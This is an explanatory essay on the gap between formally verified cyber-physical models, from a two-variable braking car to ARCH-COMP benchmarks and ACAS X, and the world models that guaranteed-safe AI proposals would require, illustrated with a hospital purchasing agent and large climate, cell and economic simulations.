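# The gap in scale between verified cyber-physical models and world models for AI that acts in the open world

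## What a verified model proves and what guaranteed-safe AI asks of it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. The proof is always about a model, which is a set of equations and rules that represents the real system. The method was first developed for computer programs and digital circuits, and engineers later applied it to cyber-physical systems, which are physical processes controlled by software, such as a car with automatic braking or a quadrotor. Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals for doing something similar with advanced AI systems. Such a system would come with a proof that its effects on the world stay within acceptable limits, or with a calculated bound on the risk that they don't.

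Cyber-physical verification and guaranteed-safe AI both need a model of whatever the system acts on. For a braking car, two numbers are enough. For an AI system that writes software or advises patients, the model might have to cover much of physical, social and economic life, and experts disagree about whether anyone could build one. That disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a verified model proves, so this section starts with a very small example.

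### A car that must stop

Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, proved that a controller for automated driving within a lane is safe. The car must stop at or before a critical position, such as a traffic light or the back of another vehicle. Apart from a clock that times the controller, the model has two variables, the car's position and its speed v. Their values at one moment make up the state, and the number of variables is the state dimension, here two.

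The controller has two parts. A nominal controller does the ordinary driving and requests an acceleration. It can be any algorithm, including a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. A much simpler safety controller runs at least once every T seconds and either passes the request on or overrides it with the car's maximum braking, b. The model is a hybrid system because it combines the car's continuous motion with a discrete switch between passing on the request and overriding it. The specification, the mathematical statement of what counts as safe, requires only that the car's speed be zero whenever it is at or beyond the critical position.

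When should the safety controller override? A car at speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. But the safety controller cannot wait until exactly 10 metres remain, because its next chance to act may be T seconds away, and until then the nominal controller might accelerate as hard as it is able to, at a rate A. So it passes a request on only if the distance left is at least

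vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).

The first two terms give the distance the car would travel during the interval, and the last gives the distance it would then need to stop. If T is 0.1 seconds and A is 2 metres per second squared (illustrative values), the threshold is about 11.4 metres.

The proof rests on the condition that the distance left is never less than the stopping distance, v²/(2b). Selvaraj and colleagues carried it out in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, in three steps that are easy to retrace by hand. First, the condition holds at the start by assumption, since no controller can stop a car in time if it begins too close. Second, each pass through the control loop preserves the condition. If the safety controller brakes, the distance left and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the margin stays the same. If it passes the request on, the threshold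 already leaves enough road for the worst request. Third, the condition implies the specification. At the critical position the distance left is zero, so v²/(2b) must also be zero, which means the car is standing still.

A condition like this is called an invariant because, once true, it stays true however long the system runs. The letters b, A and T stand for any positive values, so one proof covers infinitely many cars.

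### One run and all runs

Selvaraj and colleagues also plot a simulation of the same model. The critical position is at 28 metres, and the car follows its nominal controller for 4.15 seconds before the safety controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The simulation helps show how the model behaves, but it covers only one starting state and one sequence of requests. To be certain by simulation alone, an engineer would have to simulate every starting state and every disturbance, and there are infinitely many of both.

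Reachability analysis gets around this by moving a whole set of states forward at once. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Maler, 2014) describes it as a breadth-first counterpart to simulation, which computes all the states possible one step after the current set, then repeats the process from those. The reachable set is all the states the model can enter from a given set of starting states and disturbances. Suppose the car starts in the first metre of road at between 9 and 10 metres per second, and its brakes slow it at between 5 and 6 metres per second squared. It will stop between 6.75 and 11 metres. The model allows every deceleration in the range without assigning probabilities, which verification researchers call nondeterminism. The proof about the braking car also uses nondeterminism. It allows the nominal controller to request anything between its limits,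 so the proof does not depend on how that controller works.

Exact reachable sets are available only in special cases, so engineers usually compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones. For the car, this might be the interval from 6 to 12 metres. If the obstacle stands at 15 metres, it lies outside the interval and the car is safe. If it stands at 11.5 metres, it lies inside the interval and the analysis reports a danger that does not exist. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) treats such false alarms as acceptable in safety work because the method never makes the opposite error of declaring a model safe when it can reach an unsafe state. A method with this property is called sound. An over-approximation that covered the entire road would also be sound, but it would be useless to the engineer. A guarantee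 that is true but too weak to separate safe actions from unsafe ones is called a vacuous bound.

The horizon of a prediction or proof is the length of time into the future that it covers. The car above comes to rest within two seconds, so a two-second horizon covers everything of interest, but most systems don't stop so soon. Maler's procedure can handle an unlimited horizon only if it reaches a step that adds no new states, which may never happen. For hybrid systems in general, as *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) notes, whether a given state is reachable is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. Tools therefore work only up to a fixed time and a fixed number of mode switches. An invariant can cover unlimited time because it is proved by induction. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to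 combine reachability computation with induction. If the reachable set over a single control interval is proved to stay safe throughout and end inside the set it started from, the system is safe for all later time. Finding a suitable set or condition is the hard part, and Selvaraj and colleagues found theirs by hand.

### Where the proof stops

A valid proof can still certify something false about the car. Selvaraj and colleagues give an example in which a less cautious version of the controller replaces the worst-case acceleration A in the threshold with the acceleration the nominal controller requested. Suppose the car is moving at 1 metre per second, the nominal controller requests braking at 2 metres per second squared, and the next check is a full second away. The car stops after half a second, having travelled 25 centimetres. But the formula applies the braking for the full second,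 as though the car then went into reverse, and returns a required distance of only 10 centimetres. If the line is 20 centimetres away, the safety controller approves the request and the car crosses the line.

They caught the error because their model covers every moment between checks. If it had covered only the end of each full interval, KeYmaera X would have accepted the wrong formula with a correct proof, because the mistake would have been in the model.

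The tools must also be trustworthy. Hellwig and colleagues point out that reachability programs round their numbers and that nobody had formally verified a tool of the fast kind they use, so they use KeYmaera X to check the results.

Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs apply to a deployed car only as far as the model and its assumptions are valid. Their model assumes, for instance, that the car tracks each requested acceleration accurately. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) studied this link between model and machine using a real car brake on a test bench. Safety carries over from model to machine if the model's reachable set contains everything the machine can do. Nobody can check that for every possible run, so they widened the model's uncertainty until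 it enclosed the measured runs and then calculated how likely it was to enclose the next one. The expected probability is at least 1 − p/(n + 1), where p is the number of parameters fitted and n the number of tests. A model with ten fitted parameters therefore needs 999 tests for a guarantee of 99%. They had only eight, which could not support a guarantee above 89% even with a single parameter, and they say a useful guarantee would take considerably more. The guarantee also covers only future runs that are statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones, and all eight used the same sequence of commanded pressures.

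Even for one brake, the evidence that the model matches the real brake is statistical, and the proof's guarantee applies to it only if the model is accurate.

### The three components of guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed the general form of this work as a standard for AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed-safe AI system has three components besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds how far it does, relative to the world model. In the braking car, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on what the nominal controller may request, the specification is the rule about zero speed,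 and the verifier is KeYmaera X.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that without a world model, a verifier can check only which outputs follow from which inputs, when safety usually depends on what those outputs cause in the world. In their formal version, the world model takes the present state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution to allow for uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to, like the range of braking forces above. The specification assigns each pairing of an AI system and a world model a value between 0 and 1, the verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

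Their Definition 3.1 sets three conditions. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The verifier should supply a quantitative guarantee, which may be a full proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation increases. The third condition, which determines the scale of the whole undertaking, is that the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should conservatively over-approximate these effects.

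How much the world model must cover depends on what counts as "relevant". Dalrymple and colleagues say that it "need not be a 'complete' model of the world", and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the context of use. This matches how verification already works. The model of the braking car leaves out the passengers and the paintwork because neither affects whether the car stops in time. A coarser model may also make verification easier, though Dalrymple and colleagues note that it may predict less accurately. The ideal is a sound abstraction, a smaller model that allows for every behaviour of the larger one.

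But a broad specification makes many facts about the world relevant. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They accept that a robust version of that rule would need a very detailed world model, since whether advice is harmful can depend on many such facts. Whoever writes the specification therefore largely determines, even unintentionally, how large the model must be.

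The words "where feasible" matter almost as much. In the work on the brake, safety proved for the model holds for the machine because the model over-approximates the machine's behavior. If a world model omits some route to harm, the verifier can return a valid proof and the harm can still occur, much as the wrong braking formula would have passed in a model that covered only the ends of intervals.

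### How one model can be larger than another

The simplest measure of a model's size is its number of variables. The earlier proof used two for the whole car. The brake that Lützow and colleagues tested needs ten, because the hydraulics respond with a delay of 0.14 seconds and the model must track nine successive pressure values as well as the friction. Dividing each variable into a hundred steps would give ten thousand combinations for the car and 10²⁰ for the brake, which is one reason engineers prefer to compute with sets. The world model that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch for a self-driving car in traffic includes the vehicle's other components, the surrounding agents and objects, the road layout, the weather, and people's preferences and objectives.

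A longer horizon makes the task harder even when the variables stay the same. The brake tests lasted 100 steps of 0.015 seconds, or 1.5 seconds in total. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. They suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues, which helps with harms that appear within that period.

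Nonlinear equations make a model harder to verify, even when the number of variables stays the same. When the equations are linear, a set of states with flat sides keeps its flat sides as it moves, so an algorithm need only track the corners. Maler reports that the most successful results in reachability are for linear systems. The brake is already nonlinear, since its torque depends on pressure multiplied by friction, and both vary.

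The rules that govern a system can also be uncertain. Lützow and colleagues fitted their equations separately to each of eight tests on the same disc and pad, and one coefficient ranged from 2.2 to 4.1 across tests that differed in temperature and in whether the surface was dry, wet or corroded. The form of those equations was settled, and only the values in them varied. For an economy or public opinion, the form is uncertain too, and it is far less clear how wide an over-approximation would have to be.

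Other agents' choices are perhaps the most awkward addition. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) extends the braking argument to an obstacle that may move towards the robot at any speed up to V. The distance the robot must keep grows from v²/(2b) to v²/(2b) + Vv/b. For the car at 10 metres per second, an obstacle that may approach at 5 metres per second raises this distance from 10 metres to 20, and even then the proof shows only that the robot will be standing still if the two collide. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour in general the same way, by leaving it nondeterministic and requiring the verifier to check every behaviour in the permitted set. For the robot, the permitted set is defined by V, which an engineer can measure. It is much less clear what would replace V for people who act on an AI system's advice or run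 its code.

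## The largest physical systems verified so far

The braking car has two variables and the brake on the test bench has ten. Published results go up to a billion variables, which Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018) reached for affine systems (linear systems with constant terms allowed) in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*. For nonlinear systems, the largest recent cases have between ten and about forty variables, and several tools cannot finish verifying them.

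Most of the current figures come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition in which developers run their verification tools on shared benchmark problems. It has no winner and is meant to show what the tools can do. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) covers linear systems. Two companion reports with the same title cover nonlinear systems (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) and systems controlled by neural networks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026).

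Two older proofs work differently and are much less affected by the number of variables. Jeannin and colleagues proved a safety theorem for ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, and *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates and reworks part of it. *Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) verifies a system in which any number of cars follow one another on a highway.

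| System | Variables | Dynamics | Horizon | Result | Soundness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine systems with special structure | Up to 1,000,000,000 | Linear | Chosen time steps | Safe at each step, or a counterexample | Numerical | Bak and colleagues |
| Heat in a block | 125,000 | Linear, no inputs | 40 time units | Peak temperature at the centre | CORA covers all times, JuliaReach only fixed steps | Althoff and colleagues |
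| Random systems | 5,000 | Linear, five uncertain inputs | Bounded | Avoids the unsafe sets | Over-approximation (CORA) | Althoff and colleagues |
| Car powertrain | 51 | Linear with mode switches | 2 seconds | Gears cross the gap between them once | Over-approximation | Althoff and colleagues |
| Power grid with 14 nodes | 15, plus 27 tied to them by algebraic equations | Nonlinear | 5 seconds | Returns to its starting set after a fault | Over-approximation (CORA) | Geretti and colleagues |
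| Quadrotor with a neural network | 12 | Nonlinear | 5 seconds | Climbs to a target height and stays there | Over-approximation | Sasaki and colleagues |
| Car in a traffic scenario | 10 | Nonlinear | One planned manoeuvre | No collision, controls within limits | Over-approximation; JuliaReach holds disturbances constant | Geretti and colleagues |
| Laub-Loomis enzyme model | 7 | Nonlinear | 20 time units | One concentration stays below a limit | Rounding included in some tools | Geretti and colleagues |
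| ACAS X | A few, for two aircraft | Hybrid | Unlimited | No collision if every advisory passes a test | Symbolic proof | *Refactoring-as-Propositions* |
| Adaptive cruise control | Grows with the number of cars | Hybrid | Unlimited | No collision | Mechanised proof | Loos and colleagues |

A fully sound result covers every moment up to the time horizon and accounts for rounding errors. Bak and colleagues check safety only at specific time steps, using numerical simulation. Geretti and colleagues describe how three of the competing tools, Ariadne, DynIbex and JuliaReach, account for numerical errors in their bounds. They mention no such control of rounding for CORA, which produced several of the largest results.

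### Why linear systems can be so large

The heated block is a benchmark from Bak and colleagues' paper. One corner of an insulated block starts hot, and the block loses heat through a single face. The model tracks the temperature at every point of a mesh laid over the block, so a 50 × 50 × 50 mesh gives 125,000 variables. The task is to find the highest temperature the centre reaches within 40 time units. CORA took about 20 minutes. JuliaReach took 53 minutes and checked only fixed time steps. Althoff and colleagues also define a version with a million variables, which neither tool solved.

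Linearity makes this model much easier to verify. In a linear system without inputs, doubling all the starting temperatures doubles every later temperature. The heated corner starts at one uniform temperature between 0.9 and 1.1, and the rest of the block starts at zero, so the model has 125,000 variables but only one unknown. A single run with the corner at 1.0 gives a temperature curve for the centre, and every other run is that curve multiplied by the corner's starting temperature. The highest peak, 0.01161, occurs when the corner starts at 1.1. At 1.0 the peak would be about 0.01055. With fifty independent unknowns, one could make fifty runs and add the results in the right proportions, which would still take little computation.

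The regular mesh helps because each point exchanges heat only with its immediate neighbours. The matrix that describes a million-point block has a trillion entries, and storing all of them would take eight terabytes. But each row has at most seven nonzero entries, one for the point itself and six for its neighbours, so a program can store only about seven million numbers.

The question also concerns only one temperature in the block, the one at the centre. If A is the matrix and x(0) the starting state, the state at time t is e^(At)x(0). The matrix exponential e^(At) is a table of how each starting temperature affects each temperature at time t, and following the centre requires only one row of it. Bak and colleagues compute only the parts needed for the safety question, using Krylov methods, which approximate a huge matrix's effect on a vector within a much smaller space. For the block with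 125,000 variables, JuliaReach used a space of 131 dimensions. Bak and colleagues say that a billion variables is an extreme case that requires "sufficient problem structure".

All five versions of the benchmark model the same block, and the extra variables only describe it more accurately, on a finer mesh, without adding anything else to the model. The peak value at the centre is 0.02966 with 1,000 points and 0.01005 with a million. Even a flawless proof on the coarse mesh would therefore apply to a model whose answer is about three times that of the fine one.

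The systems verified are smaller when the uncertainty is richer. Another benchmark in the linear report uses 2,000 variables to model a beam with one end fixed and a load pulling on the other. JuliaReach covers all times up to the horizon in 3.7 seconds when the load is unknown but constant, and in 869 seconds when the load may vary freely within the same range. CORA's time increases less, from 37 seconds to 68. Both versions have the same state dimension, so the extra time comes entirely from letting the load vary.

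The random systems are a fairer test of automatic tools because the organisers generate them on the competition server, so developers cannot tune for them beforehand. The generator puts unsafe sets close to the reachable set, so over-approximations must be tight. CORA solved the largest case, with 5,000 variables, in 27 seconds. Althoff and colleagues call progress on these problems the main advance of 2026. However, the generator produces only stable systems, in which the effect of any single disturbance eventually fades, along with the uncertainty it introduced.

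Verified systems that switch between modes are much smaller still. The largest hybrid problem in the linear report is the powertrain, with 51 continuous variables and gears that briefly lose contact when the torque reverses. A reachability tool has to work out which part of its set crosses into each new mode, and when. Uncertain timing can make this much slower, as in a benchmark about a spacecraft approaching a target, which has four variables and a horizon of 300 minutes. CORA needs 11 seconds when the spacecraft aborts its approach at exactly 120 minutes, but 239 seconds when it may abort at any time in the first 240 minutes.

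### Nonlinear systems and the cost of a grid

In a nonlinear system, runs no longer add up in this way, so an engineer can infer much less about other runs from one run. The most general alternative is to divide the state space into cells and compute an answer for each, as Hamilton-Jacobi methods do. Roughly, they work backwards through time to calculate how bad the outcome can be from each grid point under the best control and the worst disturbances. They can handle awkward nonlinear equations, but they have to compute a value at every grid point.

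With ten cells per variable, a grid over six variables needs 10⁶ cells, or 8 megabytes at 8 bytes per cell. Twelve variables, enough for a quadrotor, need 10¹² cells and 8 terabytes. A hundred variables need 10¹⁰⁰ cells, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰), so no foreseeable improvement in hardware would make it possible to store that grid.

Ten cells per variable is also too coarse for many problems. In the quadrotor benchmark, the aircraft may start as low as −0.4 and must end between 0.94 and 1.06. Ten cells spread over that range would each be 0.146 wide, which is wider than the 0.12 target band. At a hundred cells per variable, five variables need 80 gigabytes and six need 8 terabytes. A full grid therefore becomes impractical at around five or six variables.

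The ARCH-COMP tools can verify larger systems because they track the whole reachable set as a single shape. CORA often uses zonotopes, symmetric shapes with flat sides that a computer can store as a centre and a list of vectors. For the ten-variable car in traffic, CORA used at most 200 vectors, or about 2,000 numbers, whereas a grid with ten cells per variable would have ten billion cells. But a nonlinear system bends the true set, so a flat-sided shape has to be larger than the set to contain it. Each step starts from the enlarged shape, so the excess can build up.

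The Laub-Loomis benchmark, a model of enzyme activity, allows a direct comparison of verification tools. It has seven variables and a horizon of 20 time units, and in its hardest version each variable can start anywhere within 0.1 of a given value. The tools must show that the fourth variable never reaches 5. JuliaReach finished in 0.9 seconds, CORA in 248, Ariadne in 299 and DynIbex in 1,820. JuliaReach's final range for that variable was 0.031 wide, and DynIbex's was 2.07 wide. Both ranges contain the true one, so DynIbex's must be more than sixty times too wide, even though DynIbex split the starting set into 64 pieces to reduce the excess. CORA took 9 seconds when the starting ranges were a tenth as wide.

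This model is stable, which probably makes it much easier to verify. Two coupled oscillators, with only five variables and a horizon of 7, were harder for some tools. CORA had to split the starting set into 13 parts and add two artificial boundaries to keep the computed set from growing out of control, and Ariadne did not finish in a reasonable time. JuliaReach solved the same problem in 0.4 seconds. Because tools can differ this much, a single run time is a poor measure of how difficult a system is.

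The quadrotor is closer to what people usually mean by a verified robot. Its twelve variables describe position, velocity, orientation and rotation, and a neural network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons updates the controls ten times a second. The starting position and velocity may each vary by 0.4 in every direction, but the craft starts exactly level and without any rotation. The equations assume a fixed mass and no wind. CORA verified the five-second climb in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, a newer tool, needed 3,466 seconds and split the starting set into a grid of 1,024 pieces (8 × 8 × 8 × 2). JuliaReach could not decide the case. It succeeded only when its developers made all six starting ranges a hundred times narrower, which left a trillionth of the original volume.

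In another benchmark from Sasaki and colleagues, a neural network guides a spacecraft towards a docking target for 40 seconds. The model has four variables and linear dynamics. Simulations suggest the controller works, but CORA's reachable set grows too quickly to prove it. JuliaReach proves it only for a smaller range of starting speeds, so the full problem remains open. The report attributes the difficulty to the specification, which sets a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target. CORA solved an aircraft benchmark with as many variables as the quadrotor in only seven seconds, because the aircraft's controller is faulty and one failing run is enough to show that.

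The largest nonlinear case is a standard test model of a power grid with 14 nodes. It has 15 variables that follow differential equations and another 27 tied to them by algebraic equations. One generator loses power for 0.03 seconds, and the tool must show that the grid later returns to its original set of states. CORA took 299 seconds to show this over a five-second horizon. Its method relied on knowledge of how power systems behave to divide the grid into two subsystems. No other tool completed the task. DynIbex could in principle handle the equations, but it covered only the first half second of the horizon.

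The benchmark reports give little sign that the nonlinear limit is about to rise by a factor of a hundred. *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (2020) already included both the Laub-Loomis model and a quadrotor, although the quadrotor has since moved to the neural-network category. Geretti and colleagues describe the 2026 results on Laub-Loomis as essentially identical to those of 2025. Sasaki and colleagues find hardly any change from 2025 in which problems the tools can solve, though JuliaReach has become much faster on some. None of the controllers in their report has more than a thousand neurons. A specialist who works on one system for a year might do better than these benchmark results.

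### Proofs that do not depend on the count

Some systems have a property that makes it unnecessary to compute the reachable set. One of the nonlinear benchmarks models a chemical reaction between three substances with concentrations x, y and z. The reaction turns each substance into another, so every term subtracted in one equation is added in another. The rates of change therefore add up to zero, and the sum x + y + z stays constant. The theorem prover KeYmaera X proved this in 0.2 seconds for all time and any reaction rates. The reachability tools took between 25 and 6,432 seconds for particular rates and a time horizon of 40, and showed only that the sum stays within a narrow range.

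But someone has to find such a fact. When KeYmaera X had to follow the Laub-Loomis model step by step, it needed 23 million proof steps to cover a horizon of 0.1, while the benchmark's horizon is 20. PRoTECT, a tool new to the competition, searches automatically for a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. In 4.4 seconds it found one for Laub-Loomis that covers unlimited time. Its certificate for the coupled oscillators holds only within a numerical tolerance of 10⁻⁷. Human guidance remains a normal part of this work, since the theorem-proving part of the competition still has separate modes for fully automatic proofs, proofs from hints and proofs that follow a script (*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026).

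The proof for ACAS X depends on a very good choice of condition. The system gives a pilot vertical advisories, such as to climb or to stop descending, in order to avoid another aircraft. Its theorem uses a formula, L⁻¹, which describes the situations in which a given advisory will remain safe with no further advisory. In the basic version, the formula looks along the whole future path of the two aircraft and requires them to stay far enough apart. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* gives the theorem as

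(init ∧ L⁻¹) → [((advisory; ?L⁻¹ ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol.

The left side assumes some simple starting facts and an advisory that is already safe. The brackets describe a loop. In each iteration, the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test L⁻¹, or keeps the old one (skip). The pilot then accelerates, and the aircraft move. The star means the loop may repeat any number of times, and nocol means no collision occurs in any run.

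L⁻¹ is an invariant of this loop, as the stopping-distance condition was for the braking car, because an advisory that the system keeps is still safe and a new one has passed the test. Describing the safe region is the difficult part. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* transfers the proof to a second, explicit formula for the region, and the rest of the argument is easy once the two formulas are connected.

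The theorem depends on assumptions about the pilot, including the pilot's reaction time. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* mentions several earlier models that differ in such assumptions, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the work to games, in which the participants' choices may oppose one another. The theorem also does not apply if the onboard software issues an advisory that fails the test.

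Sasaki and colleagues include a related case in which neural networks choose the advisories. The other aircraft is flying level about 130 feet below, and the two will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. The specification requires more than 100 feet of vertical separation at each of the next ten one-second steps. The benchmark includes four initial rates of descent, from 19.5 to 28.5 feet per second. If the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools verify the two slower descents and find counterexamples for the two faster ones. If the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together, only the slowest descent passes. The original specification covers every sequence of pilot choices, but the tools checked only these fixed strategies. The counterexamples concern this set of networks and don't refute the theorem about ACAS X, because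 the networks aren't restricted to advisories that pass its test.

Scale is a problem in adaptive cruise control because every car adds its own position and speed. In the demonstration that accompanies *Adaptive Cruise Control*, each car slows down when it isn't safely behind the car ahead and speeds up as soon as it is.

A simplified version, with identical brakes and no delay, shows why the number of cars can drop out of the proof. Let the car behind have position x and speed v, and the car ahead position y and speed w. If b is the hardest braking either car can manage, the car behind should keep to the condition

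x + v²/(2b) < y + w²/(2b).

The car behind must be able to stop before the nearest point where the car ahead could stop. That point never moves backwards, because the car ahead can't brake harder than b. It can therefore replace the traffic light from the earlier proof, and the car behind can preserve the condition by braking whenever it has no margin left.

A line of a thousand cars has two thousand variables, a position and a speed for each car, but it can be verified by applying the same argument to each of the 999 neighbouring pairs, without considering every combination of positions and speeds at once. In an abstract for the Krell Institute's *SPLAT! How to Avoid Bugs while Driving on the Highway*, Loos describes the result as the first mechanised verification of such a system for an arbitrary number of cars, and credits modular methods of this general kind. She still lists scale and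 nonlinear dynamics among the main obstacles to verifying traffic systems.

The modular argument works because the cars are alike in the relevant ways and each needs little information about the others. In the simplified version, a car that hits a barrier stops faster than b allows, so the condition no longer protects the car behind it. Adding more cars that obey the rule doesn't change the proof, but adding a pedestrian would require new variables, an assumption about how people move and a new argument.

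## How large a model of physical, social and economic consequences would be

A pedestrian is a small addition compared with what ordinary office work would bring in. Suppose a network of twenty hospitals hands its purchasing to an AI agent (the network and its figures are invented). The agent reads the stock records, estimates what each ward will use, bargains with suppliers by email and places the orders, for everything from gloves to scanners. The safety specification might require that, for a year, no decision of the agent leaves a patient without necessary treatment or brings a dangerous product into use. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover all potential effects that are relevant to the specification. Here that would include at least:

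- equipment: which pumps, ventilators and scanners each hospital owns, which parts fit them and when they are likely to fail
- patients: how many will arrive, with what illnesses, and how they respond to a substitute drug
- staff: who notices that a product has changed, and what they do when the right one has run out
- suppliers: their stocks, factories, finances and honesty
- prices, including how they move when a large buyer enters or leaves the market
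- other software: the stock system, the suppliers' ordering systems and anything else the agent can reach
- people who react to the agent: sellers who learn its habits, rival buyers, and staff who stop checking its work

Part of this is easy to write down. If each hospital stocks 10,000 products, the stock levels make up 200,000 variables, and they all follow the same linear rule: tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus deliveries minus use. Engineers have verified much larger linear systems. But deliveries and use depend on everything else on the list.

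Say the agent finds a cheaper make of tubing for infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. The new tubing fits all but the oldest pumps. A ward with old pumps runs out of the original kind, and a nurse uses tape to make the new kind fit. Whether this harms anyone depends on the pump, the nurse and how sensitive the patient is to a wrong dose. A model that described equipment, staff and patients accurately but separately would still miss any harm if it left out the nurse's use of tape.

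Harm can also reach hospitals that the agent has never dealt with. For example, a factory might make 1,000 boxes of a drug a month for ten hospital networks that each need 100. After a rumour of a shortage, nine of the networks order 120 boxes to be safe, and the factory divides its output in proportion to the orders. The tenth network orders the 100 boxes it needs and receives 85. The factory's output has not changed, so the rumour alone has caused the shortage. To predict this, the world model would need the ordering rules of all ten buyers, and some of them may be AI agents too.

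### From the planet to a single cell

Researchers have built very large models of some of these parts separately. Weather, for example, belongs in the model because a storm can close a port or flood a factory. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of the planet's atmosphere, ocean, land and vegetation on a 1.25-kilometre grid. The atmosphere has 336 million grid cells in each of 90 layers, and every cell has values for wind, water vapour, carbon dioxide and several other quantities. The whole simulation has nearly 800 billion (7.9 × 10¹¹) variables.

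On 20,480 processors of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, the simulation advances 145.7 days for each day of computing, so a simulated year would take two and a half days. Klocke and colleagues calculated that speed from a run of only three simulated hours, and they planned a run of 13 months. Their benchmark does not measure how closely the simulated weather matches real weather.

Each cell of this grid, about 1.25 km across, could contain a whole hospital. Some clouds are also too small for it and need a grid of a few hundred metres. According to *Towards Specialized Supercomputers for Climate Sciences* (2024), each doubling of horizontal resolution requires 8 to 16 times as much computing. Three doublings, which would reduce the spacing to about 156 metres, would therefore take 512 to 4,096 times as much. That grid would still be too coarse to show whether the drain outside a particular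 warehouse will overflow.

The simulation also produces one possible history at a time. Klocke and colleagues estimate that JUPITER could simulate thirty years of two future warming scenarios, running each scenario three times, in a little less than half a year in total. The three runs sample the variability of the weather, but a verifier would have to enclose all of it.

Living things are harder to simulate. In 2022 a group at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell, a bacterium with just under 500 genes. The model covered 7,000 processes that copy and use genetic information. It followed thousands of components as they diffused through the cell, met and reacted, according to Illinois News Bureau's *Researchers simulate behavior of living ‘minimal cell’ in three dimensions*. The cell has two billion atoms, according to Salian's *NVIDIA GPUs Enable Simulation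 of a Living Cell*, but the model did not simulate each atom. Zane Thornburg, who led the work as a graduate student, told Salian that calculations at that level would take years.

The same laboratory has since simulated the full cell cycle, in which the cell copies its chromosome, grows and divides. Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports that simulating the 105-minute cycle took six days on two graphics processors, one for copying DNA and the other for everything else. On average, the simulated cycle came within two minutes of the real one, an error of about 2%. However, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, used imaging data from real cells to constrain how the simulated cell grows, so the match is probably not a fully independent test. They also found that no two simulated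 cells turn out the same, because chance affects the reactions, so the model predicts a spread of outcomes as well as an average.

At this speed, the cell simulation runs about 82 times slower than real time. The planet simulation runs 146 times faster than real time, but it uses ten thousand times as many processors.

More detailed models can simulate much less time. BioExcel, a European centre that develops molecular simulation software, has modelled the same kind of cell in near-atomic detail. So far it has simulated a scaled-down version for 100 nanoseconds, and one cell cycle lasts 63 billion times longer.

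Models of more complicated cells are at an earlier stage. *Spatially resolved reaction–diffusion modeling reveals effects of intracellular spatial heterogeneity* simulates how yeast switches on the genes for digesting one sugar, over 60 minutes, and presents this as a first step towards a model of the whole yeast cell. A human cell has more than 20,000 genes. Computing power is only part of the difficulty. *Virtual cells*, a review of the field, points out that large networks of genes and proteins require extensive parameter estimation, which means measuring or inferring how fast each reaction runs.

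A purchasing model would predict reactions to a substitute drug from the proportion of patients who reacted badly in clinical trials and hospital records, rather than by simulating all of a patient's cells. This takes far fewer variables, but its accuracy depends on how closely next year's patients resemble the ones in the records.

### The economy around the hospital

Economists have built models that simulate individual households and firms, each of which follows simple rules. They call each simulated person or firm an agent, which is unrelated to an AI agent. One of these models, by Poledna and colleagues, represents the whole Austrian economy at a scale of one to one. Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, reports that it has 8.8 million agents and needed a supercomputer cluster and 500 runs. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a review,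 calls it the most influential model of its kind so far and reports that it can compete with the standard statistical and theoretical models at forecasting data that its builders had not used.

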